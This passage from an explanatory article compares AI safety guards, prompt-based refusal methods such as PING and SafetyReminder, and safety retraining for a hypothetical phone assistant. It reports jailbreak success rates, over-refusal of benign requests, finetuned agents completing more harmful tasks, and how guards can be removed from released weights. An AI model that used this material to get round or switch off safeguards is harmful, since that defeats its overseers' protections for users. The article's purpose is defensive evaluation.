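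Anthropic also reversed some of the damage without retraining Fable 5 itself. At launch, the guard blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. The company asked experts for comments, rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. Some of the reduction came from the looser rules, so the 85% doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

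More capable models may also need stricter guards. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its stronger cybersecurity skills. Its guards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

Guards make benchmark scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The article points out that the public can't use the model without its guards, but scores measured with them on can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the guards. The phone company should test its assistant with the guard on, because callers will use that version.

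### Guards on a finetuned agent

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested ready-made guards on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking links or running code. They first finetuned several models on harmless demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate then rose from 2.4% to 22.4% on ordinary web tasks, but also from 23.8% to 61.9% on harmful ones.

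Their own remedy, PING, starts each of the agent's responses with a fixed piece of text, which the agent then continues. The wording of that text matters a great deal. When every response began with "I can't", the Llama agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on ordinary web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on simulated household tasks that it solves by writing code.

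Hahm and colleagues searched for better wording by having a language model write 100 candidates over 20 rounds. They scored each candidate on how often the agent refused harmful tasks and completed harmless ones, and used the best so far to guide later rounds. The search needed little data, using only seven harmful tasks and seven harmless ones for web navigation.

They then compared PING with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two openly available text guards, on coding agents. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful tasks refused, followed by the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

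| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned agent alone | 3.2 / 83.9 | 2.6 / 71.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.8 / 79.0 | 12.2 / 71.0 |
| WildGuard | 26.9 / 83.9 | 12.2 / 71.8 |
| PING | 69.5 / 79.0 | 35.6 / 68.6 |
| PING and Llama Guard 3 | 71.8 / 76.6 | 38.8 / 68.6 |
| PING and WildGuard | 80.8 / 79.0 | 39.1 / 68.6 |

WildGuard didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks either agent completed, but it missed most of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 missed even more with Gemini and lowered that agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 5 points, or six of the 124 tasks. PING led to many more refusals but lowered the completion rate by 3 to 5 points. Adding WildGuard to PING raised refusals further without lowering the completion rate any more.

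The baseline for the Llama agent is uncertain. Its success rate on the household tasks is 71.8% in this comparison and 84.3% in the experiment with "I can't", though both are supposed to describe the finetuned agent without any protection. If the higher figure is right, all the methods in the table reduce the success rate by more than they seem to.

One likely reason the guards missed so much is that they learned mainly from harmful conversations, whereas an instruction to delete an important system file can look like routine technical work. Hahm and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a guard that does well on general tests may do badly on a narrow application, so the phone company should test one on its own kind of request before relying on it.

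PING also has practical limits. Hahm and colleagues couldn't control how Gemini's responses began, so they added text to the end of the user's prompt instead. This worked well for Gemini's coding tasks, but in a web test, Llama refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks with this method, compared with 79.4% when the text was added to the start of its response. A phone assistant would also speak the added opening aloud unless the company removed it.

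### A reminder partway through an answer

A learned prompt can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues noticed that vision-language models tricked into giving a harmful answer often end it with a warning. They concluded that the models can still recognize the harm, but do so too late. Their method inserts a soft prompt into the answer while the model is writing it. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors like those that represent words in the model's input. Training sets these vectors directly, so they don't have to correspond to real words.

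1. The training set contains 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests with images, each with the beginning of an answer.
2. The researchers place the soft prompt, four vectors long, after that beginning. They train it so that the model refuses after a harmful beginning and continues normally after a harmless one.
3. They also train the soft prompt to make harmful and harmless cases easier to separate in the model's hidden states. A small classifier, trained earlier on 512 written prompts, measures this.
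4. When someone uses the model, the system tries out the soft prompt after every 16 tokens. If the classifier's score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays in the text. Otherwise the system removes it, and the model carries on as before.

The table compares this with BlueSuffix, which cleans up the text and image before the model receives them and then adds a safety message. Attack success is an average over six tests. The ability score and refusal rate come from MM-Vet, a set of 218 ordinary image questions.

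| | Attack success (%) | Ability | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1 | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| with the reminder | 5.0 | 28.0 | 3.7 |
| with BlueSuffix | 42.5 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 | 52.3 | 3.7 |
| with the reminder | 4.7 | 52.6 | 4.1 |
| with BlueSuffix | 15.3 | 13.4 | 35.8 |

The reminder made both models much safer with no measurable loss of ability, and it added only one to three refusals on the 218 questions. MM-Vet questions don't look dangerous, though, so they are an easy test of over-refusal. BlueSuffix also left all the weights unchanged, but Qwen2-VL lost about three quarters of its score. Refusals can explain only part of the drop. The cleaning may also have removed details that the questions asked about.

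An earlier version of the work, *The Safety Reminder* (2025), gives less favorable results for Qwen2-VL. The model's ability score fell from 59.0 to 55.8, and refusals rose from 1.4% to 4.6%. The method also slowed the models by about 10%. A more ordinary soft prompt, placed before the request and trained on the same small dataset, lowered Qwen2-VL's ability score to 31.3. Deleting that soft prompt would restore the original model exactly, though Tang and colleagues call the drop catastrophic forgetting.

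The same paper tests the detector that decides when to insert the reminder. On 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, LLaVA's detector caught 98.5% of the harmful ones, and 87.8% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 55 of the harmless prompts, or nearly 14%. If only 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, as in the phone example, it would flag about 1,360 harmless requests and 98 or 99 harmful ones. The assistant would be very frustrating to use if each flag led to a refusal, but a flag only inserts the reminder, and the model can still answer. This is probably why LLaVA's refusals on MM-Vet rose by only 1.4 points.

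### What a transcript leaves out

The simplest guard for the phone assistant would transcribe each call and run a text guard on the transcript. But a transcript usually leaves out tone of voice, background sound and signs that the caller is a child. In AOR-Bench, only the background sound shows that a request is harmless, so a guard that receives only the words could not recognize it as harmless. The guard could also miss requests whose words are ordinary but that are harmful because of how someone says them or what is happening around the speaker.

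Transcription also makes mistakes. If it makes more of them with some accents, callers with those accents may get more false alarms, so the company should compare false alarm rates across groups of callers.

Images cause a similar problem. A guard that reads only the written question can't detect harm that only the picture reveals. Having another model describe the picture first helps only if the description includes the dangerous detail.

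An output guard avoids part of this problem because the assistant's language model writes its answer as text before a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. The guard gets the exact words of the answer, but it still needs a transcript to know what the caller asked. It also has to check the words before the caller hears them, since the assistant can't take them back. Checking the full answer first could cause a noticeable pause. Checking 16 tokens at a time would be quicker. At the 56 tokens per second that LLaVA reached with the reminder, each batch takes about 0.3 seconds to write, and the check itself would add to that.

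A probe doesn't need a transcript, because the hidden states it reads come from the sound. It works only if those states differ enough between harmful and harmless speech, and Yang, Qu and colleagues found them mixed together in Qwen-Audio. But working with text, Hahm and colleagues found that their finetuned agents still responded internally to harmful phrases such as "hacking tools", even though they no longer refused the tasks. An assistant that has stopped refusing may therefore still contain the information a probe needs.

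### Does a guard solve the data shortage?

A guard solves one of the phone company's two data problems. Because a guard leaves the assistant unchanged, the company no longer needs its deleted recordings to preserve what the assistant has learned. But the guard must be trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes examples of both, and the company has few harmful recordings.

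A developer can start from a public text guard already trained on a large dataset, or train a small one on synthetic examples. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) took the second approach at Apple in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. Experts wrote a few seed examples, such as requests for music that refer to self-harm, and a language model then varied the examples' subject, sentence structure and style. The guard has 300 million parameters and scored higher than a model with 7 billion on both datasets used to compare them.

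Ilin and colleagues found that adding 10,000 synthetic examples to a guard's training data had mixed effects. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard's test set but fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for examples that the guard got wrong. The generator soon produced examples whose labels didn't match their content, which are hard for the guard but useless for training. A company that generates its own data should have people check a sample of the labels.

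Showing that a guard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no flags. The company doesn't have to store recordings for this. It can run the guard on live calls for a few weeks without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and keep only the number of flags. If the guard flags 0.3% of calls, it wrongly flags at most 0.3% of them.

This count doesn't measure how many harmful requests the guard misses. To estimate that, the company still needs recordings of harmful requests. With 100 of them, a measured catch rate of 95% could be off by about 4 points in either direction.

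### Harm that a guard can miss

Some requests are harmful only in certain circumstances. In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity guards, Anthropic notes that a legitimate security test often differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorization. The wording of the request can be identical, so neither a guard nor a retrained model can always tell them apart from the text. But a retrained model can ask what the caller is trying to do, or answer the safe part of a question, whereas a guard usually has to block an answer or let it through. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers how far it can trust the caller's account, though that wouldn't help much with anonymous callers.

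Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless. An exchange guard that reads the whole conversation may detect the pattern, but not if the steps are spread over several conversations. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks of this kind. A phone company that deletes recordings to protect its callers' privacy can't do the same. A retrained model has no access to other conversations either, but it may refuse one of the individual steps.

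The case for retraining is strongest when a company releases a model's weights. A guard is a separate program that can be removed without changing the model. Claude Mythos 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic has removed some of the guards for approved users. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can likewise run it without a guard. Refusals learned in training come with the weights. Further finetuning can weaken them, even by accident, but removing them takes some work. If the phone company keeps the assistant on its own servers, callers can't switch off the guard, so this argument for retraining doesn't apply.

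### Using both

Anthropic uses guards together with safety training, access controls and later monitoring. The argument for combining them depends on whether they miss different requests. In the phone example, the guard misses five of the 100 harmful requests. If a lightly retrained assistant refuses 60% of harmful requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the guard's, it answers only two of those five. If it fails on the same requests as the guard, it answers all five.

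Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that different kinds of protection make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their probe and a separate classifier differed more in which attempts they rated most suspicious than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested on, so the advantage may be slightly overstated.

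False refusals can add up as well. If the guard stops 1% of harmless requests and the retrained assistant refuses another 0.5%, together they could block up to 1.5%. But each protection can be less strict when the company uses both. The company could lower the strength of its safety adapter until the assistant answers ordinary questions almost as well as it did in stage three, then raise the guard's threshold for flagging a call as far as it can while keeping the attack success rate acceptable.

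Hahm and colleagues come closest to testing light safety tuning combined with a guard, but their method, PING, uses a prompt instead of retraining. Cunningham and colleagues tested guards around models that already had safety training, but didn't vary the amount of training, so it's unclear how light the safety tuning could be. The company would have to try several settings of the adapter and the guard together, and test the whole system each time.
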